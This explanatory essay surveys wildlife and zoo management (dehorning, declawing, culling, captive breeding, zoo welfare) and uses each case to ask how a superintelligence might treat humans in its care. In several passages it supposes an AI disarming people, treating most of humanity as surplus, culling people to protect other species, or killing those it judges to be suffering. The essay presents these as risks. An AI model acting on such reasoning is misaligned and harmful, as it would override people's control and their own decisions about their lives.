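Rhinos seldom break out of reserves, and poachers who break in are a much greater danger to them. Between 2017 and 2023, poachers killed 1,985 rhinos in the 11 Greater Kruger reserves, or about 6.5% of the population each year, even though the reserves helped to arrest more than 700 poachers in those years and spent about $74 million on protection from 2017 to 2021. Corruption or weak courts often let poachers and gangs avoid punishment, and poverty gave people a reason to take the risk.

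Many reserves have therefore removed what the poachers come for. Horn is made of keratin, like fingernails, and it grows throughout a rhino's life, as Madliger (2021), in *Horn today, gone tomorrow*, explains. A specialist vet and a support team work as follows:

1. They sedate the rhino with a dart, usually from a helicopter.
2. They monitor its vital signs and cut off both horns with a chainsaw. The cut is above the growth plate, where new horn forms, so it is painless.
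3. They give the rhino an antidote to the sedative.
4. They repeat the operation about every 18 months, because the horns grow back.

Each operation costs about $570 and leaves 5 to 15 cm of horn, which still has some value to poachers.

### Whether dehorning stops poachers

Eight of the 11 reserves dehorned a total of 2,284 rhinos. Seven of them dehorned nearly all their rhinos within a month or two, two in early 2019, two in late 2019 and three in mid-2022. The different dates helped Kuiper and colleagues separate the effect of dehorning from other changes, such as a new police campaign, which would be unlikely to coincide with all three. They estimated that poaching fell by 78% when a reserve dehorned its rhinos (95% credible interval 38% to 92%). Dehorning used about 1.2% of the money spent on protection.

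The researchers found no clear evidence that any of the ten other measures reduced poaching, but their data may have been too limited to show an effect. They think dehorning probably still needs patrols to work, since poachers would come for the stumps if they faced no risk of arrest.

In a second estimate, dehorning appears even more effective. A horned rhino had a 13% chance of being killed by poachers in a given year, compared with 0.6% for a dehorned one. But this comparison pools all the reserves and years, and dehorned rhinos may have lived in safer places or at safer times. The 78% estimate is a better guide because it compares the same reserves before and after dehorning. In Kruger National Park, poachers killed 107 dehorned rhinos in 2022 and 2023, at about the same rate as horned ones. Vets had dehorned only 50% to 55% of the park's rhinos within the previous 18 months, and poachers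 could get in easily from Mozambique.

Dehorning may have protected these rhinos partly by shifting poaching to others. Poaching declined across Greater Kruger as a whole, but there is some evidence that gangs moved to Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park, another South African rhino stronghold. Nobody knows whether dehorning would work as well if poachers had no horned rhinos to hunt elsewhere.

### Life without a horn

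Black rhinos use their horns to defend themselves and to signal their status. In *Reductions in home-range size and social interactions among dehorned black rhinoceroses* (2023), Duthé, Odendaal and colleagues studied the effects of dehorning, using more than 24,000 sightings of 368 rhinos in 10 South African reserves over more than 15 years. After dehorning, a rhino's home range, the area it regularly uses, shrank by an average of 11.7 km², or 45.5%. Dehorned rhinos were also 37% less likely to have social encounters. The researchers found no increase in deaths from natural causes.

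The ranges of dehorned females shrank by 53% and those of males by 38%, according to Windhoek Express' *Dehorned rhinos less social*. Vanessa Duthé, who led the study, suggested that the rhinos feel vulnerable without a horn and do not know that their neighbours have lost theirs too. She told Discover Wildlife that big dominant bulls might now hold less territory and father fewer calves, but the study did not establish this.

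A later study, *Does dehorning affect black and white rhinoceros home range behaviour* (Kuiper, Nowak and colleagues, 2026), found no such change. It followed 13 black rhinos before and after their first dehorning at Balule, a private reserve in Greater Kruger. Some home ranges grew and others shrank, with no consistent direction. The ranges of 16 rhinos had shown a similar mixture of changes over time before any dehorning. Ranges also did not change consistently after a second dehorning, studied in 14 black and 13 white rhinos.

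Conditions at Balule may explain the difference. It is drier than the reserves in Duthé's study, so its rhinos may have to cover more ground to find food. It is also larger and has fewer black rhinos for its size, so a hornless rhino there may meet fewer rivals. Duthé's results also varied between reserves. Ranges grew on average in one of her 10 reserves and did not change significantly in two. Her study is much larger than the Balule study, whose sample of 13 could easily miss a moderate effect. Three of the four Balule researchers also work for the reserve, though they declared no conflict of interest. On present evidence, dehorning probably makes some black rhinos use smaller ranges, depending on where they live.

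Other possible harms have been harder to find. In *Effects of dehorning on population productivity in four Namibia sub-populations*, Chimes, Beytell and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that dehorning harmed black rhinos' breeding or survival, using measures that included the time between calves and how many calves lived. The sample was small, however, according to the University of Bristol's *No evidence that dehorning black rhinos negatively impacts the species' reproduction*. In white rhinos, Penny, White and colleagues (2020) measured hormones in dung and found little sign of stress, as reported in *Negligible hormonal response following dehorning in free-ranging white rhinoceros*.

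### Is dehorning like disarmament?

Dehorning removes a rhino's weapon to keep the rhino alive, which makes it the closest animal case to disarming someone for their own safety. Reserves dehorn rhinos mainly to protect them from poachers. Scarcity is another reason, because reserves cannot afford enough rangers and cameras to deter poachers over such large areas. A smaller reason is danger to people, since rangers and poachers sometimes kill each other and fewer raids should mean fewer gunfights. The keeper's taste may even count against dehorning, as there are anecdotal reports that tourists dislike it.

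Poachers kill rhinos because the horn is valuable, not because it is a weapon. Dehorning is therefore more like persuading someone who lives among thieves to stop wearing jewellery than like disarming them, although a rhino cannot agree to it. When a government takes away a person's gun, it is usually worried about whom the person might shoot. An AI that took weapons or dangerous technology from humans would probably have the same worry, so the success of dehorning is weak evidence that such a policy would work or be justified.

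The rhino case shows that well-meant protection can have unintended side effects. If Duthé is right that each rhino feels singled out, some of the harm comes from not knowing that the others have also lost their horns. People could at least find out that their neighbours had disarmed too.

Dehorning also shows that a keeper may restrict the victim because stopping the attacker is harder. Conservationists have sometimes found gentler ways to do this that leave the animal's body intact. In Venezuela, they moved parrot chicks from their nests to a safer place each night and returned them in the morning, and poaching fell sharply.

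### Declawing cats

Declawing a cat, like dehorning a rhino, removes a natural weapon, but it mostly serves the owner. Unlike a rhino's horn, the claws do not grow back, because the vet amputates the last bone of each toe. Owners usually do it to stop the cat from scratching furniture, which is a matter of taste or convenience. Some can more plausibly say they are preventing danger to others, for example when a scratch could seriously infect someone in the household with a weak immune system.

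Other owners argue that they would otherwise have to give the cat up, and that a declawed cat with a home is better off than an intact one in a shelter. They are presenting their own convenience as scarcity. Good homes are scarce, but the cat already has one, and it is at risk only because the owner is threatening to give it up. The owner could also trim the claws or provide a scratching post.

Britain and many other European countries prohibit declawing cats except for medical reasons. In 2019 New York became the first US state to ban it, also with a medical exception. Under these laws, whether the operation is legal depends on its purpose: a vet may remove a toe bone to treat a tumour but not to protect furniture.

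Cats have this protection because people other than their owners decided that the owners were misusing their power, and those people had the authority to stop them. Humans in the care of a single superintelligence might have no outsider who could do the same.

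## Culling: killing some animals to protect a species or a habitat

Culling is the planned killing of some animals to manage a population or a habitat. The people who order it are often devoted to the species being killed. They usually do it because a reserve has more of one animal than they think its land can support, or because one species is wiping out another. Zoos that kill surplus animals give similar reasons.

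### How Kruger arrived at 7,000 elephants

Ivory hunters had wiped out the elephants in what is now Kruger National Park by 1900, according to a history by the travel publisher Africa Geographic. Elephants soon began to return. By the early 1960s there were more than 6,000, and their numbers were doubling every 10 or 11 years, according to Krugerpark.co.za's *Elephant Population Numbers in Kruger*. An elephant eats about 180 kg of food a day, strips bark and pushes over trees. Managers feared that more elephants would ruin the park for other species, and in 1965 the director of the national parks, Rocco Knobel, set a maximum of 7,000.

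Whyte (2004), in *Ecological basis of the new elephant management policy for Kruger National Park*, gives the limit as one elephant per 2.85 km², or 7,000 in 20,000 km². At a growth rate of about 6.5% a year, 7,000 elephants became 7,455, so rangers had to remove roughly 455 to get back to the limit. Staff set each year's quota from an aerial count and let the population vary between 6,000 and 8,500.

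Between 1967 and 1994 Kruger culled 14,629 elephants, about 520 a year, according to a 2026 investigation by Simon Espley, who runs Africa Geographic's safari company. Whyte, the park's elephant specialist for years, was present at many of the culls. He told National Geographic, in *Desperate measure* (2008), that the work was traumatic and that people could stay sane only by not thinking about it.

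The limit had little scientific basis. Sam Ferreira, an ecologist at South African National Parks, told an interviewer that it came from applying livestock models to wildlife. Some estimates put Kruger's carrying capacity at 2.1 to 5 elephants per km², or 42,000 to 100,000 in the whole park.

Ferreira thinks the managers who took over Kruger in 1926 also mistook an unusually wooded landscape for its natural state. Its trees had grown up over some two centuries in which hunters had killed the elephants and a cattle plague had killed many of the antelope that eat saplings. Others think the loss of trees is real and serious. The plant ecologist Eugene Moll describes places where elephants have killed the old marula trees and antelope eat every seedling.

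The culls did not save the trees either. Whyte reports that some plant species kept declining even with the population at 7,000 elephants. Jeanetta Selier, an elephant researcher quoted by Espley, says that trees went on dying at the same rate, and she suspects the park's artificial waterholes. Managers had built many of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, largely so that visitors could see animals from the roads and camps. Elephants normally gather around permanent water in the dry season and spread out when the rains come. In Kruger they could drink almost anywhere, so they fed on the same trees all year. They spent 75% of their time in the same places in both seasons, compared with 0 to 35% in most of Africa.

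The official reason for the culls was scarcity of land, but the managers' ignorance and preferences also played a part. They did not know how many elephants the park could hold, and they had made the damage worse by arranging the water to suit tourists.

### Kruger since the culls

In late 1994 an animal rights group challenged the ethics of killing elephants. After a public debate in May 1995, the parks authority suspended culling and reviewed its policy. The new policy, as Whyte described it, replaced the fixed number with a test of how elephants affected other species. It divided Kruger into six zones:

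- In two zones, managers would leave the elephants alone and expect them to increase by about 7% a year.
- In two others, they would reduce the population by 7% a year. Since these herds would also be growing by 7%, they would have to remove 14% annually.
- In two botanical reserves, they would hold elephants at the old density.

Managers would swap the treatments of the zones with growing and shrinking elephant populations once monitoring showed that too many or too few elephants had changed a zone beyond a set threshold. Whyte expected most of the reduction to come from shooting, because other reserves would take only about 60 live elephants a year and contraception cannot shrink a herd quickly.

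Kruger has not resumed the mass culls. By the early 2000s it had instead closed about two-thirds of its artificial waterholes. Selier says that more young elephants then died and the population grew more slowly. Closing waterholes limits numbers partly by making calves walk further and drink less, though it seems gentler than shooting a family.

It is unclear how much growth has slowed. Africa Geographic gives an estimate of 12,930 elephants in 2008, and the 2025 estimate was about 39,390. Together, these estimates would mean growth of almost 7% a year, as fast as during the culls. But the 2025 figure came from sample surveys, and some elephants may have walked in from neighbouring land.

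South African law now allows culling only under an approved plan, after managers have considered the alternatives. It also forbids harassing elephants, so managers may not frighten them away from trees, though they may shoot them with the right permit. In 2026 some private reserves in Greater Kruger were considering a cull to protect large trees. Espley opposes it. His company sells safaris, but the reserves still have many artificial waterholes, which supports his case. An official at one reserve told him that disagreements between landowners make the waterholes hard to close.

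### The orphans of the culls

Kruger's culling teams shot the older members of some families and spared the calves, which must have seemed kinder. In the early 1980s and again in the 1990s, managers moved some of these orphans to Pilanesberg National Park, also in South Africa, to found a new population.

Between 1992 and 1997, orphaned male elephants at Pilanesberg, aged about 17 to 25, killed as many as 50 white rhinos. They had entered musth, a state of heightened aggression and sexual activity, from the age of 18, about ten years earlier than usual. Older bulls normally suppress musth in younger ones, but the orphans had grown up without older bulls.

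Managers therefore brought in six older bulls from Kruger. The newcomers sparred with the young males and discouraged them from mating, and the killing stopped, CBS News reported. A second reserve, Hluhluwe-iMfolozi, had the same problem and received ten older bulls in May 2000. Only two rhinos died there between September 2000 and October 2001, according to *Killing of black and white rhinoceroses by African elephants in Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park*. Neither reserve had a comparison group, but the same remedy worked in both, so the lack of older bulls was probably an important cause.

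The females had problems that were harder to see. *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling* (Shannon, Slotow and colleagues, 2013) compared family groups at Pilanesberg with families in Kenya's Amboseli National Park, which people had disturbed much less. The researchers parked 100 m away and played recordings of female elephants calling. Elephants bunch together defensively when they sense a threat, so the researchers could judge from the bunching whether a family knew the caller.

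In one experiment, the researchers played calls from a familiar elephant, a less familiar one from the same park or a stranger from the other park. Amboseli families bunched most often in response to strangers, while Pilanesberg families showed no clear difference. In another experiment, the researchers altered recordings so that the same caller sounded 15, 25, 35, 45 or 55 years old. Older females usually outrank younger ones and pose more of a threat. The older the caller sounded, the more the Amboseli families bunched, but age made no difference at Pilanesberg.

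The Pilanesberg elephants bunched about as often as the Amboseli elephants, but at the wrong times. Their matriarchs were younger than Amboseli's oldest, but the result held when the researchers left those oldest ones out. The researchers could not tell whether the damage came from seeing relatives killed or from growing up without elders to learn from. The study also compared only two populations, so some other difference between the parks might explain part of the result. Still, it suggests that managers can restore a population's numbers without restoring what its members used to know.

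### Shooting one owl to save another

An American plan would kill far more animals than Kruger did, to protect another species. The northern spotted owl lives in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest, where logging destroyed much of its habitat. Barred owls, which are larger and more aggressive, have spread there from eastern North America and driven spotted owls from their territories. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. In October 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution to cancel the plan.

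Unlike Kruger's limit, the owl plan followed a field experiment. David Wiens and colleagues reported in 2021 that spotted owl numbers almost held steady where researchers removed barred owls, but fell by about 12% a year in comparison areas. This is good evidence that shooting barred owls helps for as long as it continues, but spotted owls may always need it because more barred owls can fly in.

Wildlife managers kill barred owls, a common species, because they endanger the rare northern spotted owl. The barred owls are only feeding and nesting as owls do, and they die partly because people cut down so much of the forest that both species could have used.

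### Leaving animals alone inside a fence

Managers of the Oostvaardersplassen, a nature reserve near Amsterdam, introduced grazing animals and then adopted a policy of minimal intervention. The reserve covers 56 km² of land that engineers had reclaimed from an inland sea by 1968. Its marsh attracted thousands of greylag geese, which need short grass nearby, so managers used grazing to keep trees from taking over. They brought in cattle in 1983, horses in 1984 and red deer in 1992, according to ICMO2's *Natural processes, animal welfare*, the report of an international committee on the reserve.

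The herds grew quickly, and so did the number of animals dying each winter. The ecologist Han Olff defended the policy to the German broadcaster DW, arguing that people worry about how an animal dies but neglect the rest of its life, such as whether it grows up with its parents and chooses its own herd. He said hunting would also kill animals, and would break up the herds.

In the winter of 2017–18, more than half of the reserve's 5,230 large animals died. DutchNews (2018) reported that forestry staff shot most of those that died, because they were starving. Members of the public threw hay over the fences. An official committee concluded that the reserve could support no more than 1,500 large animals, and the authorities set a cap of 1,100, according to Scotland: The Big Picture's *Rewilding Gone Wrong*.

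Meeting the cap meant shooting about 1,830 deer. A court rejected three nature organisations' objections to the cull (DutchNews, *Nature reserve cull can go ahead, 1,800 deer to be shot*, 2018). Hunters had killed 922 by February 2019, and more than 12,000 people were waiting to buy the meat (DutchNews, *Over half the Oostvaardersplassen deer now shot, 900 to go*, 2019). Rangers now plant trees, feed the animals when necessary and keep numbers down. *The Dutch rewilding project that took a dark turn* describes lush vegetation where the ground had been bare.

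Frans Vera, the biologist whose ideas shaped the reserve, still thinks the experiment should have continued. *The Oostvaardersplassen Fiasco* partly blames public expectations, since people imagined that nature left alone would settle into balance. The herds were not in a natural situation, though starvation itself may well be natural. People had made the land, chosen the animals and put up a fence that kept hungry deer from walking to better pasture. A keeper who decides where animals must live and then leaves them alone there is also making a decision about how many will starve.

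### Species or individuals

People can agree on all the facts about Kruger and still disagree about culling because they care about different things. In *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980), the American philosopher J. Baird Callicott defended the conservationist Aldo Leopold's "land ethic", which judges an action by whether it preserves the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". That community includes plants, soil and water as well as animals, and Callicott argued for putting the whole of it first. On this view, if too many deer are destroying a habitat, shooting some may be a duty.

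Callicott also wrote that an individual deer becomes less precious as the number of deer rises, and he applied the same reasoning to humans. He suggested that, allowing for body size, there should perhaps be about twice as many people as bears. He called a human population of more than four billion a disaster for the rest of nature. Peped's *Ethical Theories and the Environment* notes that critics regard such conclusions as proof that the theory is wrong.

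Tom Regan, another American philosopher, argued that every animal that has experiences, and whose life can go well or badly for it, has an equal right to life. A species has no experiences, so it has no such right. On this view, nobody may kill a healthy elephant just to benefit trees, or a barred owl just to benefit a rarer owl. Regan called the sacrifice of individuals for the good of the collective "environmental fascism".

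Regan's view has its own difficulty, which Callicott pointed out in *'Back Together Again' Again* (1998). Regan struggled to explain why people in an overloaded lifeboat should throw out a dog rather than a child, and Callicott thought it repugnant even to hesitate over that choice.

By then Callicott had rejected many of his earlier conclusions. He now held that people belong to several communities at once, such as a family, a country, humanity and the living world, and have duties to each. When these duties conflict, people should put the closer community first, unless a stronger interest is at stake in the more distant one. For example, loggers are closer to us than spotted owls, but he argued that protecting the owl should come first because it faced extinction, while the loggers faced losses that money could compensate. The loggers' interests would come first if saving the forest meant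 killing them.

### Compassionate conservation and its critics

Wallach, Bekoff and colleagues (2018), in *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation*, tried to bring concern for individuals into conservation itself. Their movement, compassionate conservation, has four principles:

- First, do no harm. Managers should be slow to intervene, and doing nothing may be the better choice.
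- Individuals matter, and not only as members of a species.
- Every wild animal counts, whether it is common or rare, native or introduced.
- People should look for peaceful coexistence, and change their own behaviour before attacking wildlife.

Wallach and colleagues do not deny that species and ecosystems have value, but they argue that a compassionate person would not deliberately cause unnecessary suffering to protect them. They also doubt that much of the killing works. In 68% of Australian conservation culls of medium-to-large wild mammals, no one monitored either the targeted animals or the species the cull was meant to help, and fewer than 3% of the culls followed basic experimental design. Kruger's trees kept dying through 28 years of culls, which supports this doubt.

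Hayward, Callen and colleagues (2019) replied in *Deconstructing compassionate conservation* that refusing to kill can cause more suffering. On Gough Island in the South Atlantic, mice that people introduced eat the chicks of the critically endangered Tristan albatross. In an interview, Wallach opposed poisoning the mice and asked what gave people the right to be "the gods of Gough Island". Hayward and colleagues answered that peaceful coexistence is impossible if one of the species dies out, and that mice would still live almost everywhere else if those on the island were poisoned.

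Critics of compassionate conservation gave other examples in which sparing some animals harmed many more. Conservationists moved koalas to French Island, near Melbourne, where the koalas multiplied, stripped the trees and starved. In one Australian national park, about 14,500 kangaroos starved in the drought of 1982–83. The critics also argued that the movement is inconsistent because it supports bringing in dingoes to control foxes and cats, though being eaten by a dingo is no kinder than being shot.

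Many of these arguments count individual victims, so they appeal to a concern that Wallach and colleagues share. Someone who cares only about individuals could still favour a cull if it prevented enough suffering. The two sides disagree most about Gough Island, where killing the mice would save a species as well as individual animals. *The Virtue of Compassion in Conservation* takes a middle position. It argues that conservationists often face tragic choices, and that compassion may sometimes lead a person to support a harmful policy.

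Wallach and colleagues (2020), in *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation*, replied that their critics rely on human exceptionalism, the belief that humans have a moral status separate from and higher than that of every other species. The charge has some force, because humans have damaged more habitats than foxes or mice have, but mainstream conservationists do not propose culling people.

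### An overseer that values humanity as a kind

Kruger's culls did little lasting harm if only the species counts. Rangers shot more than 14,000 elephants, and the park now has several times as many as when the culling stopped. A superintelligence that valued humanity in the same way could accept terrible losses and still think it had succeeded. It might protect 100 million healthy people, along with their languages and music, and regard the other eight billion as surplus, much as Kruger regarded elephants above its population limit.

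A superintelligence would still need a reason to reduce the human population. Scarcity may not be one, because a superintelligence could probably feed everyone easily. A more worrying reason is the danger people pose to other species. An AI that cared about all living things might see people the way American officials see barred owls, as a common species that is crowding out rarer ones. Callicott's remark about bears shows that a thoughtful human could reach a similar judgement about human numbers.

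Callicott's later theory avoids that conclusion, but it might not protect people from an AI. Under it, humans should favour other humans because they share a community. A superintelligence would have to decide whether it belonged to that community, and it might consider itself about as close to humans as people are to elephants. The rule that stronger interests take priority would offer some protection, since a person's life matters more than an AI's convenience. But Callicott thinks this rule can also require sacrifice. He argues that a young Frenchman in the Second World War should have left his despairing mother to fight, because the existence of France was at stake.

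Concern for each person would be safer than concern for the species alone, but it would not rule out killing. The Dutch rangers shot starving deer to spare each one further suffering. An AI with the same motive might kill people whose lives it judged too painful, whether or not they agreed. People would be safe from that only if the AI also respected their decisions about whether to go on living.

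## Zoos and captive breeding

Zoo staff decide nearly everything about an animal's life, including its enclosure, food and companions, whether it will have young, and sometimes when it will die. They control more than reserve managers, who decide where a lion may live and sometimes which mates it will meet. Much of this control is needed because zoos have little space and most of their populations are so small that unplanned breeding would soon make them inbred.

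### How zoos choose mates

The more than 350 members of the European Association of Zoos and Aquaria (EAZA) jointly manage over 600 kinds of animal through more than 500 breeding programmes, according to van Oosterhout, Helsen and colleagues (2026), in *Genomics‐informed management of ex situ populations*. The first 19 programmes began in the 1980s. They aimed to build captive "insurance populations", each able to replace a wild population if it died out, and to keep 90% of the wild animals' genetic diversity for 200 years without bringing in new animals.

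Each programme depends on a studbook, a record of every animal's parents, birth, death and moves between zoos. From this family tree, a coordinator can work out the kinship of any two animals. Kinship is the chance that a copy of a gene picked at random from one animal and a copy of the same gene picked from the other both come from the same ancestor. It is 0 for unrelated animals, 1/8 for half-siblings, and 1/4 for full siblings or for a parent and its young. The coordinator then averages an animal's kinship with every member of the population, including itself:

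mkᵢ = (fᵢ₁ + fᵢ₂ + … + fᵢₙ) / n

Here fᵢⱼ is the kinship between animals i and j, n is the number of animals, and mkᵢ is the mean kinship of animal i. Animals with a lower mean kinship have fewer relatives in the population and rarer genes, so the coordinator will want them to breed.

The average mean kinship across the whole population equals the share of genetic diversity lost since the programme began. The 90% target therefore allows an average kinship of 0.10, so a successful programme could end with animals almost as closely related as half-siblings.

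Zoos everywhere now use this method. Jonathan Ballou and Robert Lacy proposed it in 1994, after finding that it worked better than random mating or simply avoiding inbreeding, and experiments on fruit flies gave the same result, according to *16 Years of breed management brings substantial improvement in population genetics*. The method cannot fully protect a small population. Van Oosterhout and colleagues ran 1,080 computer simulations of breeding programmes, in which the harm from inbreeding peaked about ten generations after founding and the animals never became as fit as their wild ancestors.

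An animal's best mate often lives in another zoo. *White-naped mangabeys' viable insurance population within European Zoo Network* describes a programme that Barcelona Zoo coordinates for an endangered West African monkey. The programme has transferred 68 males and 57 females since 1994 to make better pairs, in some cases with assisted reproduction. Zoos also move mangabeys when space runs out or the monkeys fight.

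A superintelligence would not need to choose people's partners to prevent inbreeding, because there are more than eight billion humans. But if it kept only a few hundred people in a small reserve, it would face the same problem as Barcelona Zoo, and a studbook would be one obvious solution.

### Surplus animals

Zoo animals seldom starve or meet a predator, so a herd that breeds freely soon outgrows its enclosure. Males are often the hardest to find homes for. One giraffe bull, for example, can father all the calves in a herd, and several bulls may fight. Chance can make the problem worse when more males than females are born. A study of 2.6 million zoo birth records found skewed sex ratios in endangered species from lemurs to elephants, according to the University of Bath.

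Zoos can send surplus animals elsewhere, kill them or prevent their birth. Many have chosen to prevent births, and their populations have aged as a result. In *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos*, Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2026) analysed 774 mammal populations in European and North American zoos from 1970 to 2023. The share of animals past their breeding prime was rising in 63% of the surviving European populations and 40% of the North American ones. Most populations had fewer than 150 members, so an epidemic or a few years of failed births could wipe out a population with hardly any young animals.

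Meireles and colleagues recommend letting more animals breed and killing some of the surplus. Several of them made the same case in an earlier paper, summarised in the University of Zurich's *Rethinking Population Management in Zoos*, arguing that contraception deprives adults of the chance to raise young and that carcasses can feed the zoo's carnivores. One German zoo gets up to 30% of its carnivores' meat this way.

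All but one of the researchers behind the 2026 study work for zoos or are closely involved with them. They know the animals well, but they have an interest in keeping zoo collections going. Their data show that populations are ageing but not why, so their explanation that zoos are reluctant to kill mammals is a hypothesis.

### The killing of Marius

In February 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young male giraffe, with a bolt gun. Staff skinned him in front of visitors, including children, and fed him to the lions. More than 20,000 people had signed a petition to save him, and several people and zoos had offered him a home, as CBS News' *Danish zoo kills healthy giraffe, feeds it to lions* reported.

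The zoo's scientific director, Bengt Holst, and its spokesman gave these reasons:

- Marius's genes were already common in the European breeding programme, so his calves would have made inbreeding more likely.
- Yorkshire Wildlife Park in England offered to take him, but his older brother lived there, and Holst wanted the space for a "genetically more valuable giraffe".
- A zoo in northern Sweden also offered, but it was outside EAZA and did not want to meet the same standards. EAZA's rules also ruled out a private buyer who offered €500,000.
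- Contraceptives or castration could have harmed his internal organs, and the zoo wanted its giraffes to raise young.

Holst also compared the programme to deer parks, where managers cull deer to keep the herd healthy. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Copenhagen Zoo kills healthy giraffe, sparking controversy*, he said that what matters is whether an animal has a good life, however long it lives. The zoo soon applied the same reasoning to its lions. DW's *Giraffe killing defended* (2014) reported that the zoo had killed two older lions to mimic the natural change of generations, and two cubs because other lions would have killed them.

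Marius's genes explain why the zoo did not want him to breed, but not why he had to die. A giraffe that never mates cannot make a population more inbred, so he was a problem only because he took up space. Yorkshire Wildlife Park said it had room for an extra male, so space was scarce partly because EAZA's members preferred to save that place for another giraffe. Conservation was a weak reason too, because Marius's subspecies, the reticulated giraffe, was not endangered at the time (National Geographic, 2014). The IUCN listed it as endangered four years later.

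Holst remarked that nobody would have minded if Marius had been a pig. He was probably right, but someone who thinks killing Marius was wrong could conclude that killing pigs is wrong too.

EAZA supported the zoo's decision. Opponents had money, public attention and somewhere for Marius to go, but could not overrule the zoo.

### Pacing and infant deaths in carnivores

Marius's death provoked the outcry, but an animal's daily life in a zoo matters at least as much. A common sign of trouble is stereotypy, in which an animal repeats the same movement for no apparent purpose, such as pacing along a fence for hours.

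Ring-tailed lemurs and snow leopards seem to do well in captivity, while polar bears and Asian elephants often do badly. To find out why, Clubb and Mason (2003) compared carnivore species in *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores*. According to the Associated Press (2003), they used over 1,000 scientific articles to gather data on pacing and infant deaths for 35 species in more than 500 zoos. Species that range widely in the wild paced more and lost more of their young.

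Polar bears fared worst, spending 25% of their time pacing and losing 65% of their infants. Their typical enclosure was about a millionth the size of their range in the wild. Grizzly bears, Arctic foxes and American mink, which range less widely, paced less and lost fewer young. Clubb and Mason concluded that zoos should either fundamentally improve how they keep wide-ranging carnivores or phase them out.

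Wide-ranging species differ from others in many ways, so this comparison could not show what the animals were missing. Later evidence has also been weaker for the link with infant deaths than for the link with pacing. In *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023) tested eight traits associated with large ranges, using data on deaths among 13,518 young animals of 42 species and pacing in 456 animals of 27 species. They traced the problems to an itinerant way of life. If they are right, this is good news for zoos, because no zoo can give a polar bear 80,000 km², but some could let animals move between several enclosures.

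### Zoo elephants and wild elephants

*Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) studied 786 female elephants in European zoos. It compared the African elephants with 1,089 females in Kenya's Amboseli National Park, and the Asian elephants with 2,905 that worked in Myanmar's timber industry. The table shows the age by which half the females had died, excluding stillbirths and premature births.

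| | Born in zoos | Comparison population |
|---|---|---|
| African elephants | 16.9 years | 56.0 years (35.9 counting deaths caused by people) |
| Asian elephants | 18.9 years | 41.7 years |

An Asian elephant's first pregnancy in a zoo had a 42% chance of producing a calf that lived to its first birthday, compared with 83% in the timber camps. Asian elephants born in zoos also died earlier in adulthood than wild-born ones, which zoos typically imported at about age three, so the damage seemed to start before birth or in early infancy. Transfers between zoos reduced Asian elephants' chances of survival for four years afterwards, so a move that helps a breeding programme may harm the animal. Clubb and colleagues suspected stress or obesity but had not measured either.

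Zoos have since improved. *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* tracked European and North American elephants from 1910 and found that adults of both species were living longer, though survival among elephants under ten had not changed significantly since 1960. A study of more than 3,000 zoo elephants, led by the Zoological Society of London and published in July 2026, found that life expectancy rose by up to 21% for females and 44% for males between 1960–1992 and 1992–2024. According to ZSL (2026), it now matched or exceeded that of elephants in Amboseli, Samburu (also in Kenya) and the Myanmar timber camps. Likely causes include bigger enclosures, softer floors, better veterinary care and more natural herds.

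The Zoological Society of London keeps elephants and helped to fund the study. In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Chris Lewis of Born Free, a charity that wants zoos to stop keeping elephants, raises several objections, including that the study counted wild African elephants that people had killed. Zoo infants were also still less likely to reach their first birthday, except for African males. An official British report in 2021 found foot problems in 74% of the country's zoo elephants and stereotypic behaviour in a third.

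The objection about killings by humans matters because counting them cut the median lifespan of Amboseli's females by 20 years in the earlier study. Whether to count them depends on the purpose of the comparison. They should be left out when judging how captivity affects an elephant's health, because otherwise poaching in the wild makes zoos look better, but included when judging whether an elephant would live longer in a zoo or in today's Kenya. Zoos have probably caught up if these deaths are counted, but may still be well behind if they are not.

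Some zoos are also worse than the averages suggest. In South Korea, campaigners found the causes of death of ten captive elephants, which had died at an average age of 32. Only one had died of old age, according to The Korea Times' *Poor living conditions, stress plague elephants in Korean zoos* (2026). Outdoor space ranged from 100 to 4,980 square metres per elephant, and the legal minimum was 125.

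### Long lives and good lives

*Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) found that 84% of the 59 mammal species it studied, including every carnivore, lived longer in zoos than in the wild. It measured longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died.

This is compatible with the finding that some carnivores pace and lose their young. Tidière and colleagues left out deaths in the first year, when many polar bear cubs die, and did not measure pacing. A polar bear that survives infancy can pace for a quarter of its day and still live a long time. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* reports that polar bears in zoos have consistently survived better than wild ones.

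The elephant results also fit the pattern that zoos help most with species that breed fast and die young in the wild, where predators, hunger and disease kill many of them. Few wild adult elephants die each year, so a zoo has fewer deaths to prevent, and any harm it does is more likely to show. Tidière and colleagues found that some slow-breeding species did slightly worse in zoos, though their data on long-lived species mostly reflect older standards of care.

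Lifespan is an important measure of care, because a zoo that keeps its animals from starving or being eaten spares them real suffering. But animals can live longer while their bodies or minds deteriorate. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* reports that king penguins in zoos live to a median age of about 21, compared with 13.5 in the wild, yet chemical marks on their DNA suggest that they age faster. Early deaths also do not always indicate poor care. *Elephant Endotheliotropic Herpesvirus Impact in the European Asian Elephant (Elephas maximus) Population* reports that a herpes virus caused 33 of the 63 deaths after the first month of life among Asian elephants born in European zoos between 1985 and 2020.

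Keepers who know an animal well can disagree about whether its life is good. Kaupo Heinma, the director of Tallinn Zoo in Estonia, wants to find a bigger pool for Lielu, a seal in her twenties. Her keepers fear she is too old to adapt and might be better off alone where she is. Heinma also said the zoo should consider ending the suffering of animals that seem psychologically broken. Six department heads have asked the city to replace him, according to Daily Baltic's *Tallinn zoo staff seek director’s removal over animal welfare plans* (2026). Both sides want what is best for the animals, and knowing how long Lielu lives would not settle their disagreement.

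If a superintelligence doubled human life expectancy, that would likewise be a real benefit, but it would not show that people were living well.

### Condors and oryx

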